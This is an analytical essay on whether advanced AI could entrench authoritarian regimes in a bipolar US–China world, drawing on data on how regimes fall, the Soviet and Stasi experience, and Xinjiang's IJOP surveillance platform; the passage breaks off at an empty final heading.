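# Authoritarian entrenchment in a world divided between two AI powers

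## What entrenchment means and how authoritarian regimes have ended

Authoritarian entrenchment is a decrease in the chance that an authoritarian regime will lose power, whatever the cause. A regime is authoritarian if its citizens cannot remove it through free elections. Roughly 40% of the world's countries have such a government, according to *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018). A totalitarian regime also tries to control private life and belief, as the Khmer Rouge did in Cambodia, where they killed about a quarter of the population in four years.

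Historians have had little reason to expect any authoritarian government to be permanent. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018), a study of more than 1,900 regimes, begins by stating that "all political regimes eventually die". Advanced AI has made some people doubt that this will always be true. Regimes have mostly fallen when they ran out of people willing to serve them, and a ruler who could use machines for surveillance, enforcement and persuasion might need far fewer such people.

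The doubt is stronger because two states lead in AI and one of them is authoritarian. In a bipolar AI world, two states or blocs, called poles, hold most advanced AI capability and neither can dominate the other.

### Lasting longer, lasting for ever, spreading

Writers on AI and dictatorship often treat three claims as one: that AI will help a regime last longer, that it will let a regime last indefinitely, and that it will spread the regime's rule or methods abroad. There can be quite good evidence for one of these claims and almost none for another.

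A dictator, a regime and autocracy itself can last for different lengths of time. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014), the standard source, records 280 authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by the rules, written or not, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. Iran has had autocratic government since 1925, but under two regimes, the Shahs' monarchy and, from 1979, the clerics' republic. The clerics have changed their supreme leader without changing the regime. In these data the average dictator lasted about seven years and the median regime lasted 14. Unbroken stretches of autocracy ran much longer, because more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another dictatorship. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright 2020) uses an updated version of the data, which dates China's present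 regime from 1949. That regime has already outlived the median by more than sixty years, with no help from AI for most of that time.

A regime can last much longer than usual without lasting indefinitely. Monarchies in the 2014 data had about a 2% chance of falling in any given year. If that chance never changes, a regime has even odds of surviving 34 years. Halving the chance raises that to 69 years, which would be a disaster for two or three generations of subjects but still far from permanent. Even odds of surviving a thousand years require a yearly risk of about 0.07%, roughly a thirtieth of the monarchies' rate. Lock-in, an event after which some feature of society, such as who rules, is very likely to last for an extremely long time, would require a yearly risk around that low. If a camera network reduces protests, that is evidence that the regime will last longer, but only very weak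 evidence for lock-in.

The spread of authoritarianism is a separate matter, and it can happen through trade as well as conquest. Frantz and colleagues cite research that found surveillance technology from the Chinese firm Huawei in more than a dozen authoritarian countries, and press reports that private Israeli companies had sold spying software to several others. Such technology may help the governments that buy it stay in power longer, even if they don't adopt another country's ideology.

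How likely this looks depends heavily on which claims are combined. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice on large global problems, estimates a less than 1% chance that totalitarian rule will dominate much of the world and then last for millennia. It admits that this calculation is highly simplified. It also suggests that the most likely route may be a regime that takes control of one great power and stays there.

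### How regimes have fallen

Geddes and colleagues sorted the authoritarian regimes that ended between 1946 and 2010 by the event that brought each one down. Their book also describes how many people it takes to bring down a regime by each method.

| How the regime ended | Share | Whose cooperation it took |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 35% | A few officers |
| Election | 26% | Up to half the adult population, at little cost to each |
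| Popular uprising | 17% | Many civilians, for days or months |
| Insurgency | 8% | Many armed people, sometimes for years |
| Rule change by insiders | 8% | The ruling group |
| Imposed by a foreign state | 4% | Another country's forces |
| Dissolution of the state | 2% | Varies |

Coups top the list because they need the fewest people, and those people already have weapons. Elections may rank surprisingly high because the category includes votes that a ruling party expected to win but lost, and votes that a departing military government organised to choose its successor. China's rulers removed the possibility of losing power this way long ago, without AI, by holding no contested national elections.

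The table has no separate row for two endings that matter a great deal for the argument about AI: a successor who turns out to be a reformer, and an elite that stops believing in its own system. Geddes and colleagues recorded events, whereas loss of belief is a motive, which may lie behind a rule change, a negotiated election or an army's decision to stay in its barracks. Djuve and colleagues, who went back to 1789 and used finer categories, found that changes guided by incumbents were about as common as coups. Many of these changes, such as mergers of monarchies or colonial transfers to self-rule, had little to do with loss of belief. But liberalisation guided by incumbents was a common ending in its own right, and it peaked around the end of the Cold War.

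The greatest threat to dictators has come from insiders. Svolik (2012) distinguishes two problems that every dictator faces, controlling the masses and sharing power with the elite. Roughly two thirds of the dictators in Svolik's records for 1946 to 2008 lost power by unconstitutional means. Insiders overthrew more than two thirds of that group, or nearly half of all dictators in the period. But in the 2014 data, the dictatorship survived the dictator's fall about half the time, because the colleagues who removed a ruler frequently kept the rest of the regime in place.

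A tool that protects the ruler does not necessarily protect the regime. In the chapter *Why Dictatorships Fall*, Geddes and colleagues report that concentrating power in one person lengthens the life of military-led regimes but shortens the life of party-based ones. China has a party-based regime, so if AI frees a Chinese leader from the need to satisfy senior colleagues, the leader may be safer and the Party's rule more fragile.

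The mix of endings has also changed. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright found that of the 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, about a third fell to coups and 16% to protest. From 2001 to 2017 the figures were 9% and 23%. They conclude that mass protest is now the main threat to dictators, and describe protests as level with elections. But their *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* attributes ten of 44 falls to protest and 19 to elections. Protest comes first only if one also credits it with the elections that crowds forced, which is reasonable in some cases, such as Egypt in 2012, but is a judgement. There is a similar shift, on a smaller scale, among individual leaders. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* reports that the share of autocrats removed by revolts rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War.

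I would not — nor would most historians — extend these lines very far.

Djuve and colleagues found that every major way of ending a regime has come in waves. Coups were rare around 1800 and again around 1900, but became more frequent after each period. Uprisings peaked in 1848, in the 1920s and in the past decade or so.

Dictatorships have grown more durable. The typical one lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and nearly 25 since then, according to a Democracy Digest report on work by Kendall-Taylor and colleagues. Digital tools may have helped, but another explanation is that many fragile regimes fell around the end of the Cold War, leaving the sturdier ones.

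### Which AI tools might close which exits

Surveillance could help authoritarian regimes prevent organised revolt. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, needed about one spy for every 66 citizens, and few governments can build a network that large. Software can now search bank records, medical files, camera footage and messages for signs of dissent, and the police can then detain a handful of organisers before a crowd forms. Targeting so few people also helps a regime avoid making new enemies, as indiscriminate repression tends to do. Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships which stepped up digital repression, a measure that covers censorship, monitoring and internet shutdowns, faced a lower risk of protest. These regimes also lasted slightly longer, but the effect was not statistically significant.

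Elite defection occurs when the officers, officials or party leaders on whom a ruler depends withdraw their support. The proposed way to prevent it is automated enforcement, meaning software or machines that detect, decide on and carry out coercion that once needed human officials. Officers have power over a dictator because they can disobey, and a drone fleet under the ruler's direct control would remove that power. Dictators have long tried something similar with people. Many recruit a second armed force from their own region, party or ethnic group. Geddes and colleagues found that rulers with such a force began to interfere in army promotions in almost 10% of the years studied, against about 5% for rulers without one. Officers tolerate more interference when they expect a coup to fail. But the members of a loyal militia can still change their minds, a risk that automation is meant to remove.

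Loss of belief is harder for AI to prevent. The proposed tool is the ideologically constrained model, an AI model that its developers train or filter to keep its answers within a government's political line. The argument is that if students, journalists and junior officials use such a model to read and draft, fewer of them will encounter a developed alternative to the system they serve, and fewer reformers will rise through its ranks. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about what people will think decades from now and has not been tested. 80,000 Hours adds that an AI system could keep pursuing a ruler's goals after the ruler dies, which would address the problem of succession, the weakness that the economist Bryan Caplan stresses.

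If these tools worked, preventing coups alone would raise the median life of a regime from 14 years to about 22, with every other risk unchanged. Preventing every domestic kind of ending in the table would raise it to about 230 years, because only foreign intervention and the dissolution of the state would remain, and these account for 6% of past endings. The estimates are rough because they average over very different regimes and treat the kinds of ending as independent, whereas opponents pick whichever method looks feasible and may switch when a government blocks one. Still, they show why preventing only one kind of ending achieves so little, and why other states matter so much once a regime has prevented the domestic ones.

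### The two AI powers and the question between them

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available AI models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, but these are some months behind. China also has much less computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. It is therefore debatable whether this is a bipolar world, in which neither side can dominate. China is the main example here because it is the only authoritarian state near the frontier, but another autocracy could catch up, and a democracy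 with advanced AI could become authoritarian. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examined six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found some of the same dangerous features under elected and unelected governments, including human oversight that existed mainly on paper and the use of administrative data for policing.

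A democratic rival might keep an authoritarian power from eliminating every way its regime could end. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge, and 80,000 Hours worries about a totalitarian world government because no outside state would be left to put pressure on it. Invading a nuclear-armed power is hardly an option, so a rival would instead have to shelter exiles, show that another system works, or pull so far ahead that the ruling party reforms to keep up.

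The same rival gives the regime a reason to build surveillance and automated forces quickly, and gives its officials a reason to close ranks. The Cold War offers some support for this worry. Military dictatorships were most common at its height, and the number of dominant-party dictatorships fell by about half when it ended. Geddes and colleagues attribute the pattern to the support that Washington and Moscow gave to friendly dictators. But this evidence is about client regimes, and the Soviet Union, one of the two rivals, collapsed while the rivalry was still on. It remains unclear whether a democratic rival would check the entrenchment of an authoritarian AI power or speed it up.

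## The Soviet bloc as an authoritarian pole that did not last

The Soviet Union is the one completed historical case of an authoritarian state that was one of the world's two leading powers for decades. From the late 1940s, it and the Communist governments of Eastern Europe opposed the United States and its allies. The East European governments fell in 1989 and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, even though no foreign army had invaded and it still had thousands of nuclear weapons.

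### Caplan's dilemma

Much of 80,000 Hours' worry about permanent dictatorship comes from Bryan Caplan. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived because of their nature or because of luck, and he leaned towards luck.

The argument starts from the claim that bad government and the misery it causes are not enough to bring down a regime willing to kill millions of people. Stalin and Mao were very secure while their policies starved millions, and reform began later, when conditions were comparatively good. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once in power, and it took a world war to remove him.

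The death of a leader changed the Communist regimes from within. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin after 1953, killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let some anti-Stalinist writers publish. Deng Xiaoping made similar changes in China after Mao died in 1976. Caplan thinks these successors could have gone on as before but were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

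Caplan thinks they softened mainly because they could see how other people lived. News of richer and freer countries got past the censors, and senior officials were the most likely to travel, so those closest to power could see most clearly that their system was failing. A regime can prevent this by isolating itself, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, and Caplan expects that to work for a few generations. But a closed society cannot borrow ideas, so its growth slows, and its neighbours may eventually get far enough ahead to remove the regime at little risk to themselves. The regime must either expose its future leaders to demoralising influences or fall behind.

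A totalitarian world government would escape the dilemma. Caplan estimates a 5% chance that one will emerge within a thousand years and then last a thousand more. He lowers the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and raises it to 25% if only one is left. He admits these are guesses, but they show how much his argument depends on there being countries outside the regime.

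The argument is less comforting in the case of China. Caplan concedes in a footnote to the chapter that merely authoritarian regimes face only a weak form of the dilemma, because many of them provide reasonable prosperity, which makes a look abroad only mildly demoralising. He counts China after Deng as authoritarian. An official from Shanghai who visits California today has much less reason for despair than a Soviet official had in 1975.

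The other qualification concerns the penalty for falling behind. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6*, a 2021 Econlib post on George Orwell's *1984*, Caplan observes that nuclear weapons let North Korea's rulers ignore world opinion however backward their country becomes. The Soviet Union had far more nuclear weapons than North Korea, so if falling behind hurt it, the harm must have come from something other than the threat of conquest.

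### The Soviet record after Stalin

Khrushchev's reforms fit the first half of the argument well. They also demoralised many of the Party faithful, who heard from their own leaders that Stalin had been a tyrant. Yet the Party stayed in power for more than thirty years afterwards. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him peacefully and shut down public discussion of past "mistakes". They did not return to mass killing, and found that jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the country afraid. Milder rule at home also did not stop Moscow from sending tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

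Khrushchev, a softer successor, ended the terror but left the regime in place. China is an even clearer example, because Deng changed the economy far more than Khrushchev did and the Communist Party still governs fifty years after Mao's death. Caplan's mechanism is a reason to expect totalitarian rule to become authoritarian, but that change alone does not remove the regime from power.

The reason successors soften is also in some doubt. In Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan offers a domestic explanation. He argues that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to the top, whereas stable regimes attract "slightly squeamish risk-averse opportunists", who outnumber the believers after a couple of generations. A reader, KevinDC, had suggested that founding dictators also eliminate anyone nearly as ruthless as themselves,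 leaving only milder people to take over.

If selection was the main reason Communist regimes softened, a Soviet Union with no rival would have mellowed too, and the West deserves less of the credit. These cases cannot show whether it was, because all of the regimes had richer countries to compare themselves with. North Korea, which has softened least, is both unusually isolated and hereditary, so it fits the theory about foreign comparisons and KevinDC's theory equally well. It fits poorly with Caplan's version, in which hereditary rulers should be the most likely to give up power peacefully.

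### Stagnation, overstretch, nationalism and Gorbachev

Caplan argues in the chapter that the Soviet Union need not have collapsed if the Politburo had considered only hard-liners for the leadership in 1985. By then the Party had few reliable veterans of the Stalin years left, and it appointed Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. In later commentary, Caplan adds that Gorbachev did not grasp how dangerous reform was until only mass murder could have restored control, and that he was too squeamish for that.

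Economic historians would object that Gorbachev had reasons to take the gamble. Walter Süß describes some of them in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's handbook on the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. Under Erich Honecker, East Germans had accepted political compliance in return for a rising standard of living. Central planning could not produce enough to sustain that rise, so the government borrowed from the West. Its exports were also becoming less competitive. To earn a million West German marks, East German industry had to spend 2.5 million of its own marks in 1981 and 4.2 million in 1988.

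The claim that bad performance is harmless to a dictatorship may hold only where people obey out of terror, as they did under Stalin. Honecker's subjects obeyed partly because life was getting better. A government that has given up mass killing needs something else to offer, which would explain why stagnation became dangerous only after Stalin's successors had softened their rule. Süß adds that even citizens who supported the system could hardly deny that it was losing the contest with the West, and that the dictatorship came to seem illegitimate as a result. This supports Caplan's point about comparison but extends the effect from the elite to the public.

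The military burden made matters worse. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union could not afford to fight in Afghanistan, intervene in Poland, support its allies in the Third World, subsidise Eastern Europe, raise living standards and catch up with new technology all at once. The bloc had missed the revolution in microelectronics. Süß blames this on bad priorities, the system's general inefficiency and a kind of double embargo, in which the Soviet military kept its technology from civilian industry and Western governments restricted exports through a committee called CoCom.

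Moscow had become less willing to use force to control its allies well before Gorbachev. In November 1980, as mass protests challenged the Polish government, East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, pressed Moscow for joint action, arguing that force had worked in 1953, 1956 and 1968. In December 1981 the Soviet leadership decided against any intervention, partly for fear of Western sanctions, and Poland's own government imposed martial law instead. Moscow then funded economic aid to Poland at its other allies' expense, cutting oil deliveries to East Germany by two million tonnes. The Soviet leaders were not reformers, but they had less money and more to lose than in 1968.

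Nationalism best explains why the Soviet Union split into fifteen countries instead of becoming a milder dictatorship, as China had. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, and in December 1991 Ukrainians voted for it by about nine to one. John Alcorn, another of Caplan's readers, suggested that national feeling in the satellite states had also helped to weaken the rulers' resolve. National grievances were old, however, and had not threatened the state while Moscow was willing to crush them. Reform was probably the trigger, and nationalism then made it very hard to reverse. China is less vulnerable to this kind of nationalism because about nine in ten of its people belong to one ethnic group.

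Gorbachev's choices seem to explain when the Soviet bloc collapsed better than why it was under pressure to change. A hard-liner appointed in 1985 could perhaps have held on for many years, since North Korea and Cuba survived worse economic conditions than the Soviet Union's. But that leader would have faced the same technological lag and costly allies.

### The rival as an excuse for repression

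Caplan also argues for the opposite effect in Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 5*, where he says Stalin kept the Soviet people in constant fear of invasion because the fear excused oppression at home. The regime could blame foreign enemies for the people's suffering and accuse anyone who complained of helping those enemies. Caplan adds that power-hungry leaders don't need to be geniuses to discover this, because they naturally make enemies and soon notice that conflict strengthens their hold on power.

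A foreign rival can therefore disillusion a regime's officials or help unite them. Alcorn asked how both could be true, and why Stalin's successors lost their nerve if war justified repression so well. Caplan replied with the theory about selection, which does not really explain when one effect outweighs the other. Orwell avoided the problem in *1984* by making all three superpowers equally miserable, so that their citizens feared foreign enemies but had no reason to envy them. The Soviet bloc's rival was both frightening and attractive.

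From the late 1950s, the Stasi attributed dissent at home to its Western enemy as a matter of principle, and it used the term "political-ideological diversion" for both dissent and Western influence. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records, officers classed people who publicly voiced deviant opinions as carriers of this diversion and watched them accordingly. Party and Stasi officials even considered the beat music on Western radio part of it.

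The Stasi expanded its surveillance even when relations with West Germany improved. Its network of informers grew after the uprising of June 1953 and again just before the government built the Berlin Wall. It also grew during the détente of the 1970s, passing an estimated 200,000 by the middle of the decade, because more contact with West Germany meant more Western influence to guard against.

A more threatening West did not always pull the bloc together either. When both sides stationed new nuclear missiles in Europe in the early 1980s, the East German leader Erich Honecker said he did not want "the devil's stuff" on German soil. Moscow demanded unity, but East Germany had ties with West Germany that it could no longer ignore. A single bloc is too little evidence to show which effect is usually stronger. That would require comparing many autocracies.

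### What surveillance cost when people did it

By the end of the 1980s the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and about 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the agency that took charge of its files after 1990. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs had revised the usual estimate of 174,000 informers. The higher figure meant one informer for every 89 citizens, or one informer or officer for roughly every 60. To match that combined ratio, China would need more than 20 million officers and informers.

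About 620,000 people informed for the Stasi at some point between 1950 and 1989. Most did so out of conviction, few for money, and fewer still because of blackmail. They typically kept informing for six to ten years or longer, and more than half belonged to the ruling party. The Stasi Records Archive holds 111 kilometres of documents, even though officers destroyed many files in the Stasi's last weeks.

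Much of what informers collected was trivial. In a handwritten report, a young informer in Potsdam said that the local New Romantics wore black suits with trousers too short, put as many frills as possible on their shirts and listened to The Cure and Bronski Beat. The report included names and addresses. An officer had to recruit this informer, arrange secret meetings, read the pages and decide whether any of it mattered.

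*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) estimates how Stasi spying affected the people who lived under it. Simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places would mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state. The paper gets round this by using district borders. Berlin made policy for the whole country, but each Stasi district office chose its own methods of surveillance, so the density of informers could change sharply at a border where little else did.

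The study compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. To isolate the influence of the district office, it predicted each county's informer density from the average density in the rest of the district. Informers who actively spied made up 0.38% of the population in the average county, ranging from 0.12% to 1.03%. The study used a survey that began in East Germany in June 1990 to follow people according to where they had lived before the Wall fell.

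One more active Stasi informer per roughly 700 residents (one standard deviation) reduced people's trust in strangers by about a tenth of a standard deviation, well over a decade after the Stasi had gone. It also lowered the probability that they intended to vote by 4.5 percentage points, cut their monthly income by 84 euros, and raised the time they spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. Differences in informer density between neighbouring counties were unrelated to differences in their turnout, religion and unemployment in the 1920s and 1930s, which makes it more likely that the spying caused the harm.

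Lichter and colleagues measured outcomes after reunification, so their results do not show whether heavier spying delayed protest or prolonged the regime. It may well have, since people who distrust their neighbours find it harder to organise, and East Germany had no national uprising between 1953 and 1989. But if spying also made people poorer before 1989, which the study did not test, the Stasi was reducing the prosperity that the government offered in exchange for obedience.

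Lack of information did not bring down the regime. Süß explains that the Stasi had to contain the political consequences of a decline whose causes it could not remove, and that many of its officers knew this was hopeless. Their attempts to tackle the causes with their own methods only drew the ministry into more and more areas of life. In the autumn of 1989 even Erich Mielke, the minister since 1957, recommended the kind of solutions he had called capitulation when Polish leaders considered them eight years earlier. Mielke left office on 7 November, and the Wall opened two days later. On 4 December civil rights activists occupied the Stasi's building in Erfurt, and on 15 January 1990 a crowd stormed its headquarters in Berlin.

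Caplan doubted that surveillance does much to make totalitarian rule last, because it exposes dissidents but does little to find closet sceptics inside the party. East Germany gives this view some support. Its secret police, the Stasi, was unusually large even for the Eastern bloc, yet the regime fell within months of those in less heavily policed neighbours. But all these regimes depended on Moscow, and its refusal to rescue them could have outweighed any advantage the Stasi provided.

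### The checks that operated

Several things limited this authoritarian pole, and each would stop working under fairly specific conditions.

| What limited the regime | When it would stop working |
|---|---|
| Leaders died, and their colleagues could not be sure what the candidates to replace them believed. | The ruling group can detect private doubts, or no longer needs to replace its leader. |
| Future leaders could see that people in rival countries were richer and freer. | The gap closes, or officials can deal with foreigners without losing faith. |
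| Isolation made a country poorer and technologically backward. | The regime can keep up without foreign ideas and goods, or can survive without keeping up. |
| East European governments relied on Soviet troops, which Moscow became less willing to send. | Each government can suppress a revolt with its own forces. |
| Repression took hundreds of thousands of people, who could lose faith or disobey, as troops did when they refused to fire in 1989 and 1991. | Machines do so much of the work that refusals no longer matter. |

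Only the comparison with richer countries and the cost of isolation clearly require a freer rival. Western pressure also contributed to Moscow's reluctance to send troops, since Soviet leaders feared sanctions in 1981. Succession problems and the need for willing enforcers would exist even without a rival.

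## Xinjiang's platform for deciding whom to investigate

In Xinjiang, a region in China's far west, software helps the authorities find out whom to suspect, a task for which East Germany's secret police relied heavily on informers. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) gathers records on the region's residents, checks them against a long list of things the authorities consider suspicious, and sends names to officials, who investigate. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the platform.

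The authorities use the platform in a crackdown on Xinjiang's roughly 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Repression there escalated sharply after Chen Quanguo became the region's Communist Party chief in August 2016, according to Human Rights Watch's *China decade of impunity for crimes against Uyghurs* (2026). The authorities then detained an estimated one million Uyghurs in "political education" camps.

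Two sources show how the platform worked at the height of the crackdown. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security firm, reverse-engineered it. The China Cables, secret government documents from 2017 that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in 2019, include four bulletins with orders to local officials about people the platform had flagged. James Mulvenon, an expert in authenticating classified Chinese documents, called the leaked documents "very authentic". The app shows which questions officers had to answer, and the bulletins show what happened to the people flagged. How the central system worked is still largely unknown, because Human Rights Watch had no password for the app and never connected to the platform's servers.

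### From a record to a name

Much of the data comes from machines. Cameras, some with facial recognition, film the streets. "Wi-Fi sniffers" collect the identifying addresses of phones and computers, and petrol stations make drivers swipe an identity card before they can fill up. Devices at some checkpoints also read the identifiers of passing phones without notifying the owners. The platform also appears to draw on electricity readings and parcel deliveries, and a national identity number links the records to a person.

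Officials collect the rest by hand, on home visits, in the street and inside the camps. The app has fields for a person's height, blood type, car colour, bank account, religion and politics. It also has a menu of 36 "person types" marked for special attention, including unofficial imams, people who have stopped using a smartphone and people who seldom use their front door. A separate list covers 51 internet tools deemed suspicious, including WhatsApp. Most of these behaviours are legal, and many have no clear connection with terrorism.

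The platform's rules for flagging people seem to have been quite crude. Human Rights Watch describes much of the system as simple conditional statements, such as one that flags a driver for investigation if the car is registered to someone else. A phone dropping off the network, a long stay abroad or a relative's new phone number can also trigger an investigation. It is unclear whether the central system also used more advanced statistical methods.

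Other flags came from searches that an ordinary database could have run, such as comparisons of lists. The Xinjiang Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017) describes a search of the 1,869,310 Uyghurs who had used the file-sharing app Kuai Ya, or Zapya, in the previous year. The platform compared them with lists of unofficial imams, fugitives, people who had gone abroad and their associates, and produced 40,557 names. *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) concerns 4,122 people who had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same identity card.

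### From a name to a detention

An officer receives the order on a phone, as an "investigative mission" with the person's details and a form to complete. For unusual electricity use, the form has a menu of answers: the person has bought new appliances, is renovating, is a farmer, owns tools with no reasonable domestic use, or has no explanation. The officer picks one and says whether the police should investigate further.

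A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin described how such an inquiry could go. An official phoned her mother and asked how long she had had her phone number. When she said 11 years, the official replied, "You're lying, it's 7!" Her mother was frightened and accidentally hung up. She then used her son's identity card to get a new SIM card. Two days later, the authorities detained her and her son for buying it and using it to call Aylin, who was abroad.

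Checkpoints worked faster. The app's code contains three responses for when a checkpoint matches someone to a list: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, scanned her identity card at the entrance to a shopping mall in 2019. An alarm sounded and the guards pulled her aside.

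*Bulletin No. 14* (2017) has the best figures on what happened after the platform flagged people. It covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017, when the platform sent local governments the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons".

| What happened | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Education and training", meaning the camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| Detention not possible for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
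| "Preventative surveillance" | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

Two thirds of these people were detained. At that pace, the four prefectures alone would have detained a million people in about 14 months.

The high share does not mean the software was good at finding dangerous people. Bulletin No. 20 told officials to check the Kuai Ya users "one by one", put anyone they could not immediately clear into "concentrated training", and report within three days. A flag therefore led to detention unless an officer found a reason to prevent it in that short time.

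Local officials still seem to have made a great deal of difference. All four prefectures used the same platform, but the share of flagged people who ended up in a camp or a cell ranged from about a third in Kizilsu to more than nine tenths in Hotan. The bulletin's local totals do not quite add up, but the errors are too small to explain this gap. The flags may have been more serious in Hotan, or more of the people flagged in Kizilsu may have moved away, but the zeal of local officials probably explains some of the difference.

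The bulletin also lists the obstacles officers had met. Some people had left the area, some had phones registered under false names, and some had died but their documents were being used by somebody else. Public officials and university students were "difficult to handle". The platform also had large gaps. *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) concerns 637 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and entered China in the past year. The authorities could establish that 75 of them were still in the country, but did not know whether the other 562 were.

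People did nearly all the work inside the camps. The leaked camp manual required guard posts, patrols, double-locked dormitory doors and a stay of at least a year. Staff had to accompany anyone who left for medical treatment, and local police were to keep former detainees in their "line of sight" for a year after release.

### How many people it took

The software matched records, issued alerts and assigned investigations, while people entered data, searched phones, visited homes, judged explanations, made arrests and guarded the camps.

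Human Rights Watch reports that since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 cadres (staff of government agencies, state companies and public institutions) to visit and watch people in their homes. From October 2016, officials also had to stay regularly with Turkic Muslim families. The New York Times' *He Helped China Repress Uyghurs. He Says He's a Victim, Too* reports that tens of thousands of police officers carried out the repression.

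These figures allow only a rough estimate. If all the cadres served at once, alongside 50,000 police, there was one official for about every 50 Turkic Muslims. If only a third of the cadres were on duty at any time, with 30,000 police, the ratio was closer to one in 135. The Stasi had about one full-time officer for every 180 East Germans. Cadres were not trained secret police and many had other duties, so the comparison slightly overstates the Stasi's relative efficiency. But both estimates leave out Xinjiang's camp guards and informers. Turkistan Times' *Former Chinese Police Officer Exposes Endless Prison Cycle in East Turkestan* summarises an interview in which Zhang Yabo, who policed a village in Hotan until 2023, said that every village had several informants and that local police relied on them to keep control.

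The software probably added to officials' workload. Checking 40,557 Kuai Ya users in three days meant about 13,500 cases a day. If a pair of officials could handle four cases a day, that list alone would have occupied nearly 7,000 people. One official lamented that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up with the platform that "their eyes are so tired and reddened".

### What the software changed

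The platform left officials some room for judgement, since the four prefectures treated the people it flagged differently. Mulvenon therefore went too far when he told ICIJ that it substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgement. But it did narrow that room. A village policeman who might once have ignored a neighbour's long trip abroad now had an order from above, a form to fill in and a deadline. The app also scored officials on the tasks they completed and let supervisors follow their progress. Failure could be dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities, because the same campaign detained officials seen as disloyal.

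Enforcement was only partly automated. Software did much of the detection and made some of the decisions, and the authorities used the results to direct a very large human force. Zenz (2023), in *Select Committee Written Testimony*, likewise describes an unprecedented build-up of police forces, complemented by advanced surveillance technology. If the officials had refused to act, the platform would have kept producing lists, but nothing would have happened to the people on them. The platform gave a nervous leadership a way to notice quickly when an individual official was not acting.

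Even one of the most intensive surveillance systems in the world did not stop subordinates from lying to their superiors, an old problem for dictators. *Xinjiang's Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended*, a Foreign Policy article from April 2026, reports Zhang's account of working at a county's re-education headquarters in 2019. County officials had carried out sweeping detention orders and then hid the true numbers from their superiors because they feared being punished for governing an "unstable" area.

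The software's clearest advantage over older methods may be economic. Under Mao, the state largely confined people to the places where they were registered to live, which is incompatible with a market economy. Human Rights Watch argues that Xinjiang's checkpoints restored much of that control in a graded form, letting some people travel freely but setting off an alarm if others left their home district or entered a mall. This lets a government restrict selected people while everyone else goes to work. But according to Zhang, mass detention removed so many workers that local officials later struggled to fill their quotas for state labour programmes.

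### Beijing's defence and the UN's findings

China's government says that it was fighting terrorism. Riots in Xinjiang's capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them from China's Han majority, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. The Chinese embassy in London called the China Cables documents "pure fabrication and fake news". It said that the centres provided vocational training, that trainees' personal freedom was "fully guaranteed", and that there had been no terrorist incidents in three years.

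An end to attacks would be a benefit, but it would not justify detaining people because they could not explain a phone or a trip. The claim about personal freedom is also hard to reconcile with double-locked doors. Beijing could have settled some of this by letting investigators in. ISHR's *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report* recounts that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Michelle Bachelet, asked for unrestricted access in September 2018 and had no progress to report three years later. She eventually visited China in May 2022.

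OHCHR (2022), the assessment Bachelet's office issued that August, found that grave abuses in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity. According to the UN (2022) announcement, it judged that allegations of patterns of torture and ill-treatment were credible, as were individual reports of sexual violence. China "firmly opposed" the release (The Geneva Observer, *Note verbale on China's position on the "OHCHR Assessment"*) and then dismissed the findings. In February 2026 Bachelet's successor, Volker Türk, said he regretted China's lack of follow-up.

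### The system since the camps

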